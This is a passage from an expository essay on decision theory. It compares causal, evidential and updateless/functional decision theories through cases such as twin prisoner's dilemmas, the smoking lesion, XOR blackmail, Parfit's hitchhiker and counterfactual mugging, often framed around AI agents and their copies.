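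A source of randomness that the seller can neither predict nor detect would protect the system, as would pessimism about uncertain deals of the kind just described. Repeated dealings would also help. If the seller bases its forecasts on the buyer's record, refusing today causes the seller to be more likely to predict a refusal tomorrow, and a seller that predicts a refusal puts $3 in both boxes. A causal agent that understood this could find it worthwhile to build a reputation for refusing. The most exposed system is therefore one that meets the seller only once, has no record to protect, and whose code or weights the seller already has.

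The sequential version suggests how one might detect such a system. The system would pay a fee in advance to have a deal withdrawn, even though it is free to turn the deal down.

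## The case for evidential decision theory: copies, correlation and unwelcome news

The causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money because it ignores the evidence its own choice provides about the boxes. Evidentialists think an agent should always take such evidence into account. On their view, a causal agent compares its options using estimates it doesn't believe.

EDT is also the simpler theory. It needs only conditional probabilities, which have an exact definition, while philosophers still disagree about what causation is. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that in Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility, an act's evidential expected utility is its desirability. Causalists therefore have to say that rational agents sometimes pass over the most desirable act available. Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Weirich (2015) reviews under the same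 title, builds on this simplicity. If an agent can choose well without information about causes, a theory of choice doesn't need that information.

### Two copies, one decision

Newcomb's problem can't settle the argument, since a causalist can always reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Evidentialists therefore like a case with no predictor. Suppose an AI is a deterministic program, so the same inputs always give the same output. Someone copies it, moves the copy far away and feeds both programs the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about how much money it gets itself.

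A causal agent takes the $1,000. Suppose it is 99% sure that its copy will do the same. It values taking the money at $1,000 plus a 1% chance of a million, which is $11,000, and values sending the million at $10,000. That $10,000 is a strange value, because if the agent sends the million, so does its copy, and the agent receives $1,000,000.

An evidential agent expects $1,000,000 if it sends the money and $1,000 if it doesn't, so it sends the money. No signal passes between the programs, but what one does settles what both do. If one writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's, and neither could make the two boards differ, even for a reward of $10 million.

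David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against a twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so causalists can again say that taking the $1,000 dominates. The evidentialist replies that this argument relies on the two outcomes in which the programs act differently, which the program knows are impossible. Also, nobody in this case is rewarding irrationality. CDT probably looks worse here than in any other case.

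Ahmed's Betting on the Past also involves no copy. Alice believes that the past determines everything she does, but that she still chooses freely. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and Alice can't affect the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Weirich gives the causalist's reply that, once P is false, Bet 2 would have lost her even more. That is correct, but avoiding the larger loss is little comfort, since she could never have suffered it. Schwarz does not share Ahmed's conclusion but still calls the deterministic cases "a powerful challenge to CDT".

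Ahmed also tries to use the dominance argument against its proponents. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before opening anything, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A causal agent that thinks the predictor probably expected two-boxing will take both boxes and bet that the predictor was right. This combination earns $25 whatever the prediction was, while taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong earns $75 either way.

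Weirich replies that the test of rationality applies to single choices, not to sequences of choices. Some causalists say the same about the two-day version of the Adversarial Offer. This reply is consistent, but it makes dominance a less basic principle than it seemed in Newcomb's problem.

### Copies that do not always match

The evidential argument doesn't need a perfect copy. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes two prisoners who each care only about their own sentence. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. A prisoner who is 80% confident that the other will choose as she does expects to serve four years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing.

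An evidential AI does not always cooperate with a copy of itself. Language models usually draw random numbers as they write, so two copies with the same weights and the same prompt can give different answers. The copies share the same probability of giving each answer. In a twin prisoner's dilemma with small payoffs, the agent's score is as follows:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
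| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

In effect, each player decides whether to give up one point so that its copy gains two. A causal agent defects, because defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does.

For an evidential agent, the answer depends on how unsure it is of its own tendency. Let t be its chance of cooperating in this situation. The copy has the same t, but the two draw their random numbers separately. If the agent doesn't know t, then its own act is evidence about t and so about the copy. Write E for the average over the agent's beliefs about t:

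P(copy cooperates ∣ agent cooperates) = E(t²) / E(t)

P(copy cooperates ∣ agent defects) = E(t − t²) / (1 − E(t))

Cooperating is worth one less than twice the first probability, and defecting is worth twice the second. The agent should therefore cooperate when the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half.

The agent might be certain that t is either 0 or 1, and think the two equally likely. It then knows that its copy will match it, as in the deterministic case. It might instead have a uniform prior, which treats every value of t between 0 and 1 as equally likely, or a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The last row below is for an agent that knows t exactly.

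| Belief about t | Copy cooperates, if agent does | Copy cooperates, if agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

EDT recommends cooperating in the first case and defecting in the second. In the third case the two acts tie. An agent that knows t learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it defects, as a causal agent would.

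A single rule covers all four. Let m be the average value of t on the agent's beliefs, and v the variance of t, which measures how spread out those beliefs are. The gap between the two conditional probabilities works out as

v / (m(1 − m))

The denominator is the total variance of the act, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The ratio is therefore the share of that variance that comes from not knowing t, rather than from the chance that remains once t is known. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating when that share is more than half. When m is ½, the total variance is 0.25, so v has to exceed 0.125. The value of v is 0.25 for the first belief in the table, about 0.083 for the uniform prior and exactly 0.125 for Beta(0.5, 0.5).

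The threshold depends on the payoffs. Let g be what an agent gains by defecting when the copy's choice stays fixed, and k what it gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. If g is the same whatever the copy does, the share has to exceed g/(g + k) for an evidential agent to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a twin dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Here g is $1,000 and k is $999,000, so a share above 0.001 is enough. An evidential agent with a uniform prior therefore cooperates in this game, although it defects in the game for points.

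An AI with good statistics on its own behaviour therefore has less evidential reason to cooperate with its copies. If it starts from a uniform prior and then reads a log of n of its past choices in the same situation, the share falls to 1/(n + 3), whatever those choices were. The agent was already defecting in the game for points, and in the million-dollar game it stops cooperating once the log has more than 997 entries. People rarely know themselves this well. Few people could say how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors, for example. A developer, however, can run a model on one prompt thousands of times and show it the results.

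This result is awkward for evidentialists because two copies that have read a long log both defect and get $1,000 each, while two copies that knew less about themselves would have got $1 million each. An evidentialist could answer that the log describes an agent that hadn't read it, so an agent that has read it is in a new situation and may again be unsure how agents in that situation behave. This may restore some of the correlation, but a developer could also log the choices of copies that had read the earlier log.

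The same dependence on self-knowledge limits evidential arguments for cooperating with distant agents that merely reason alike. This dependence is separate from how training changes a model's views, although reinforcement learning on this game made one language model, Kimi K2.6, more sympathetic to CDT.

### The smoking lesion

The usual defence of EDT against its most famous counterexample also relies on self-knowledge. The counterexample supposes that tobacco companies were right when they suggested in the 1950s that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Philosophers often replace the gene with a lesion, so the problem is known as the smoking lesion.

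*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns a utility of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. If someone's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, then the evidential expected utility of smoking is −7.2 + 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −2. EDT seems to recommend that she give up smoking, although she is sure that this won't protect her. CDT recommends that she smoke, since smoking is one unit better whether or not she gets cancer. Almost everyone agrees with CDT here, including many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

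The evidentialist's answer is the *tickle defence*. If the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, then a woman who notices the desire (the "tickle") already has evidence that she carries the gene. Among people with that desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't. Once she takes the desire into account, her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT also recommends smoking.

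The defence assumes that the gene works through desires and that she knows what her desires are. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that she is then choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, accepts that reply but doubts that rational agents must know their own desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose in line with its desires, and an agent could do that reliably without being able to report them.

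Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal the hidden desire, because someone who finds herself deciding to smoke learns that she wants to. Schwarz thinks she learns this too late. While she is only leaning towards smoking, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, the evidential value of abstaining is undefined.

Schwarz also offers a version that might escape the defence. The gene causes a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The person choosing doesn't know that she lacks the gene. She has a mild desire to smoke and a much stronger desire to avoid cancer. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would show that she doesn't have the gene, so EDT recommends abstaining. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. It requires someone not to know whether she has an irresistible craving.

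The smoking lesion is a much weaker objection to EDT than its fame suggests. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, call it "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They point out that nobody would smoke in a population of evidential agents, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. An evidential agent goes wrong only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know that they do.

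The tickle defence can also undermine EDT's case for one-boxing. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, applied it to Newcomb's problem too. If the predictor relies on beliefs and desires that the agent can notice in itself, then once the agent has noticed them, its choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends two-boxing. An evidentialist who wants to justify both smoking and one-boxing has to say that the predictor responds to something the agent can't detect before it chooses. That is plausible if the predictor runs the agent's code to the end, but much less plausible if it relies on age and education.

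### Managing the news

Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends managing the news, and so "commends the ostrich as rational", underlies the smoking example. The crude form of this charge is unfair. Someone who fears that her candidate lost yesterday's election gains nothing, by EDT's standards, from writing a victory headline on the newspaper, because she knows she wrote it herself. Ahmed argues that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend taking a pill that makes people believe all is well. Isaacs and Levinstein, who criticise EDT, agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that it doesn't recommend this.

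EDT sometimes recommends paying to stay ignorant. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays. An evidential agent that sees the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent is therefore willing to pay a large part of the million not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein find this only mildly embarrassing, because the agent is at least paying to avoid a later choice that it can already see would lose it money.

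That excuse doesn't apply to their own example. Captors flip a fair coin in private, and will torture John if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green, and if it landed heads, these odds are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red too. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John now sees a red light, doesn't know which round it is, and is sure that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

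If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Philosophers disagree about how memory loss should affect such probabilities, so Isaacs and Levinstein also work out a version in which one round's light is bright and the other's is dim, in random order. In that version, the chance of torture is about 86.7% given that John pays and 90% given that he doesn't, so under EDT he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

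Paying doesn't prevent torture, because the coin has already landed and people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Those who pay only see more red lights, so each light is weaker evidence of torture. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the evidence comes from the choice itself and not from a feeling that precedes it. Requiring agents to make only ratifiable choices would plausibly change the verdict, but such rules sometimes forbid every option, as in the Adversarial Offer. John only has to predict himself, so the case doesn't need an exotic predictor. A program that restarts without its memory and knows its own habits could be in the same position.

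EDT can also lead an agent to make a worse choice just because it expects to make it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips its choice, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence that a ray has struck, in which case it would lose $900 overall. So it takes the $1, which confirms its belief. An evidentialist can fairly ask why any agent would start with that belief, but EDT gives an agent that has it no reason to take the $100.

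### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a harder case for EDT, called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is true. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The letter says that either the house has termites or she is going to pay, but not both, which logicians call "XOR". The predictor sends it only if that statement is true. The LessWrong page *termite dilemma*, which uses the problem's other name, records Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

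If she pays after receiving the letter, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. An evidential agent therefore pays. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites and so it treats their probability as the same whether or not it pays.

The average costs of the two policies, before anyone knows whether a letter will come, favour refusing.

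| | House has termites (1%) | House has no termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on receiving a letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses on receiving a letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Homeowners who pay have termites as often as those who don't. Paying means losing an extra $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house is fine, which adds $990 to the average loss. An evidential AI that manages ten thousand such buildings would expect to pay about $9.9 million in response to about 9,900 letters, and about a hundred buildings would still be infested.

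Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the usual repairs don't help. The agent can know everything about its own desires and still pay. Paying is also ratifiable, because an agent that knows it will pay still prefers paying. The homeowner pays even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it sends letters by the same rule but is right about her only 55% of the time. After a letter, her probability of termites is about 0.8% given that she pays and 1.2% given that she refuses. On a million-dollar loss, that difference is worth about $4,000, so she pays the $1,000.

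An evidentialist can point out that among people who get a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out nearly all the people who would refuse, because they have healthy houses and never get a letter. Before any letter comes, EDT recommends committing to refuse, and an evidential agent would pay up to $990 to do so. Without that commitment, it pays the $1,000 once the letter arrives. An agent that chooses its policy in advance and sticks to it refuses, because the policy affects whether a letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

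CDT's success in this case does not carry over to close variants. Suppose the predictor announces that it has already put termites only in the houses of people it expected not to pay. A causal agent reasons as before that paying can't remove termites, so it refuses and has termites. An evidential agent pays $1,000 and has none. In both cases EDT treats paying as a way of influencing the termites. This is a costly mistake when their presence has nothing to do with how the agent decides, but it helps when a predictor placed them based on how it expected the agent to decide.

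### When evidentialists end up poorer

XOR blackmail weakens the evidentialists' favourite argument, that their agents end up richer. Weatherson (2024) attacks that argument directly in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* with a guessing game. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses the result. The demon has already predicted what the player would announce for each result. If the announcement doesn't help it work out how the coin landed, it guesses at random.

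| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, every player says Up. After tails, an evidential player reasons that if it says Up, the demon will have expected this and will guess at random, so the player will average 34. If it says Down, the demon will have expected that and will guess correctly, but the player will get 44, so it says Down. Its announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed, and it gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player using the version of CDT that Gallow defends says Up both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and the player averages 127.

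This doesn't show that Gallow's theory is right, and Weatherson doesn't claim it does. If the prize of 400 were instead below 60, the evidential player would win more on average, even though that prize is irrelevant to what to say after tails, the only point where the two players differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't use average winnings as their test, because EDT itself judges each choice by what can still happen. An evidential player asked to fix both announcements before the coin landed would have chosen Up each time and also averaged 127.

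## The case for choosing policies before the evidence arrives

An evidential player would win far more in Weatherson's guessing game if it committed to both announcements before the coin landed. An updateless agent plays as if it had made that commitment.

### Scoring the plans

The agent starts by listing its policies. The guessing game has four, because the player can say Up or Down after heads and Up or Down after tails. The agent scores each policy using its prior probabilities, which are one half each for heads and tails. Always saying Up averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. Saying Up after heads and Down after tails, as the evidential player does, scores 42. The reverse policy scores 14, and always saying Down scores 11. The agent therefore adopts the policy of always saying Up before it looks at the coin, and says Up whichever side it sees.

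If the coin landed tails, that last step looks like a mistake, and an evidential player would say Down instead. The updateless agent uses the coin's result to find the matching action in its plan, but not to score the plans again.

Dai notes in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that an agent can ignore any possible world that never runs it on its present input and doesn't otherwise depend on its answer. Ignoring those worlds leads to the same choice as ruling them out by updating, so updateless and updating agents usually agree.

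### From forum posts to functional decision theory

UDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky had been discussing an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT) there. Dai saw little hope that it would be published soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with a few new ones and posted the result, UDT, on 13 August, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* says that TDT works out the consequences of a choice much as CDT does, while UDT's method is closer to EDT's.

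Dai corrected the theory in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The first version had the agent pick the best output for the input it received, which Dai had wrongly assumed would always produce the best overall policy. In an example from LessWrong, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

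When an agent running the first version sees heads, it chooses only its answer to heads. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it would ask for $10 on tails, asking for $10 is the better answer on heads too. The same reasoning applies on tails, so the agent can end up with $10 just because it expected to. The corrected version compares the four policies, which are worth $10, $20, $0 and $0, and asks for $20 either way. McAllister points out that the agent can do this calculation once, remember the best policy and never work out an expected utility again.

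FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, treats observations in the same updateless way but describes consequences with causal-style graphs. Dai reportedly doesn't endorse that approach. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, choosing whole policies instead of acts makes a difference to an FDT agent only in problems with several agents.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and pay the driver. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

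Once in the city, a causal agent doesn't pay, because it is already safe and gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is in the city, and paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

An updateless agent compares the two policies from its position in the desert. If its policy is to pay, it gets the lift 99% of the time, and its average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If its policy is not to pay, it loses $1,000,000 in 99% of cases, or $990,000 on average. So it pays, even though it could walk away after the lift without any consequences. Paying is the better policy as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

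Most people agree that the agent should pay. They tend to disagree with the updateless agent about the next problem, although Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are the same.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In this version, from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent, *on seeing both boxes full*, to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these average payoffs:

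| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $10,010 |

The updateless agent adopts the first policy, so it leaves the additional $1,000 behind even when it can see the million dollars.

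A causal agent takes both boxes, for the same reason as in the original problem. This time an evidential agent does too, because it can see the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them. The predictor foresees this, so both agents almost always find the large box empty and leave with $1,000.

The driver and the predictor each give the agent something worth $1,000,000 if they expect it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer the two problems differently because the most vivid detail is dying in the desert in one and the money on the table in the other. Cheating someone who saved your life also seems wrong. But an agent that cares about keeping its promises has another reason to pay, which CDT would also count. An agent that cares only about money and its own survival faces the same choice in both cases.

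Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, causal and evidential agents would both commit to leaving it if someone warned them in time, and an agent that predictably acts as if it had made the commitment gets the benefit without needing the warning. Second, an evidential agent would pay not to look, and it is odd for a rational agent to expect information to harm it. Third, agents that leave the $1,000 end up much richer. They say this last argument gives the other two their force.

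### Counterfactual mugging

In both problems so far, an updateless agent makes its sacrifice in a world where it already has its reward, either its life or a million dollars it can see. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov devised a case where the agent is asked to make the sacrifice in a world where it gets no reward. A perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

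The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. A causal agent refuses because paying won't bring it anything. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that it will get $10,000. An updateless agent scores the policy of paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing at zero, so it pays. Paying is still the better policy when Omega is imperfect, as long as it predicts both agents that pay and agents that refuse with the same accuracy, and that accuracy is above 0.505.

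In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying Omega the $100. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it couldn't have committed itself beforehand. It will never meet Omega again, so it can't be building a reputation. The coin lands tails in practically every quantum branch, so there isn't another branch where a copy of the agent collects the $10,000. Nesov then asks whether an agent that gives up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is really winning.

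Causal and evidential agents would both agree to pay if asked early enough, but the causal agent must be asked earlier. According to LessWrong, an evidential agent will commit at any time before it learns how the coin landed, as long as it regards its own decision as evidence of what Omega predicted. A causal agent will commit only before Omega has examined it. After that, nothing it does can change Omega's model of it, so it refuses to commit even if the coin is still in the air.

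*Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the case as a short program with two branches, one for each side of the coin. One branch runs the agent and subtracts $100 if it pays. The other runs Omega's prediction of the agent and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that it pays. The agent's score is the average of the two final balances, and no observation changes their equal weights. *Another attempt to explain UDT* similarly argues that the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, so learning that the agent is in the tails universe makes no difference.

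An updateless agent can do better than a causal agent even when we count only what happens in the actual world. In a symmetrical variant of Nesov's case, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent pays whichever way the coin lands and gains $9,900 for certain, while a causal agent always refuses and gets nothing. An evidential agent might pay, if it takes its answer on heads as evidence of what it would have said on tails. The variant doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where an agent that pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing back.

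### Acts the agent can see are worse

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that such recommendations are "insane". In one of his examples, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who refuse. Schwarz replies that the person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

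A harsher example appears in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, which the agent can see. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise, it would have left the box empty. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its reputation doesn't matter, and under FDT it should take the box with the bomb.

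This is good advice when judged in advance. An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of dying, while one whose policy is to take the right-hand box will almost certainly pay $100. The first policy is better for any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶. If a trillion trillion agents followed it, about one would die and each of the others would save $100. But the agent being advised can already see that it is the one that would die, and that it could survive by paying $100.

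Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the critic is holding the wrong things fixed. They think imagining a different choice with the same prediction is as mistaken as imagining that their two working calculators disagree. This is a fair reply to the claim that two-boxing dominates when the contents are hidden. It is weaker in the bomb case, where the critic doesn't need to imagine anything about the prediction. The agent can see the bomb, so if the agent takes the left-hand box, the prediction was wrong. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

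Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. Among agents facing a full box or holding a blackmailer's letter, those that follow CDT end up with more. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz grants that counting this way makes sense, and says it amounts to asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. Even then, he adds, the answer depends on the environment, because someone might set out to punish agents that use FDT.

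Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such environments. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. They haven't managed to define fairness formally, and one of their own examples is awkward for the informal definition. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The outcome depends only on what players do, yet that agent always loses and a causal agent might win.

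Schwarz's own counterexample is about a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, which leaves him worse off than a causal agent would be in his place. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a defender of FDT, Heighn, who replies that the problem is unfair because it specifies that the *father* follows FDT. The reply has some force, because if the father followed whatever theory the son follows, a causal son would have had a causal father, who would have chosen not to have children, and the son would not exist.

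Some critics think these arguments are irrelevant. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that a decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not what dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that keeps FDT's recommendations but treats them as a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self". This fits the hitchhiker, who made a promise, better than it fits Nesov's case, where the past self had never heard of Omega and so never asked for anything.

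An AI's designer chooses a policy whether or not the AI will see itself as following one, so it matters less to the designer which of these questions should be called "decision theory".

### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't do

To score a policy, an agent has to know what would happen if it followed that policy. This is easy in the problems above, where we are told how the prediction depends on the agent, but very hard in general. A deterministic program will choose only one of its options, so evaluating any of the others requires a logical counterfactual, an account of what would happen if the program produced an output that it logically cannot produce.

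Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* gives an example of how this can lead to a bad choice. An FDT agent can have $10 or $5 and in fact takes the $10. To evaluate the $5, it supposes that its decision function outputs "take the $5". That supposition is logically false, and in classical logic a logical falsehood implies every claim, including that taking the $5 earns a million dollars. By that reasoning, FDT should recommend the $5 unless some rule limits which consequences of the falsehood count.

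Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians often discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people think sensibly about what others would have predicted about them if they themselves had been different. An agent also needs far less than a complete theory, because it only has to answer questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change if the agent's own output changed.

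The reply has some appeal, but a mathematician can usually discuss a conjecture this way only while it is open. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026) argues that the problem is philosophical and may not be well posed. It defines a "computational logical counterfactual" as a claim about what would be true if a program had halted when it doesn't, or had returned something other than what it returns. Standard arithmetic can prove what any halting program returns, so supposing a different answer contradicts a theorem, and arithmetic doesn't determine which other theorems to give up. jessicata concludes that computational logical counterfactuals don't exist, that FDT needs them, and that nobody will be able to make FDT precise.

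The post criticises FDT's published formula and explicitly excludes UDT and TDT, but Dai's theory, UDT, still has difficulties. A UDT agent doesn't have to work out what would be true if arithmetic were different, but it does need probabilities for claims about its own output, and for everything else given those claims. According to LessWrong, reasoning under this kind of uncertainty has not yet been properly formalised. An agent that becomes certain of what it will do also can no longer condition on its other options, which is a problem for evidential agents too.

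Schwarz raises the more practical worry that an FDT agent may be unable to imagine changing its output in one problem while holding fixed its different output in another. If so, it may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Causalists face some of this difficulty too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a deterministic causal agent can also physically do only one thing, and has to imagine doing others. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a delivery robot that promises to use the shortest route and arrives after an hour. The customer has found a route that takes 15 minutes. The robot says it believed that route would have taken six hours, and since it never took the route, no delivery contradicted the belief. The customer could test that belief by sending another robot along the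 route and timing it, but nobody has suggested a comparable test for claims about a function returning a different output from the one it actually returns.

Some researchers try to have the agent act on what it can *prove* about its options, without imagining anything. Versions of UDT have been built this way, but in November 2026 transhumanist_atom_understander called the results a disappointment in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* and proposed a new design. For now, an updateless agent is well defined only where someone has already specified which predictions and copies depend on its policy. It has no general method for deciding whether an unfamiliar program is similar enough to count.

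### Which prior, and from how long ago

The $4,950 depends on giving heads and tails a probability of one half each after the agent already knows how the coin landed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post written soon after Nesov's, asks where those probabilities come from. In Nesov's story, the agent had never heard of Omega before the flip and had no beliefs about the coin, so its earlier beliefs, the natural source, can't supply them.

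In a variant of the story, a closed box contains one of two beings. With probability p it is a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, and otherwise it is Omega, which plays its usual game. Before the box opens, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so an updateless agent pays if p is below about 0.33. Suppose the box then opens, Omega comes out, and the coin lands tails. Although the agent can now see that the rival isn't there, it must still decide using the value p had while the box was closed.

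In the story, p is written on the box. An agent in the real world would have to estimate for itself, before seeing any evidence, how likely it was to meet beings that reward payers and beings that reward refusers. It is hard to see what could make one such estimate correct.

It is also unclear how much of its knowledge the agent should ignore. Omega might replace the coin with a distant digit of π, asking for $100 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, rewarding agents that would have paid. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can treat it like a coin. If the agent has worked out that the digit is even, it pays only if it reasons from a state in which it didn't yet know this. A reasoner that knows all of mathematics has no such state to reason from, so it would refuse.

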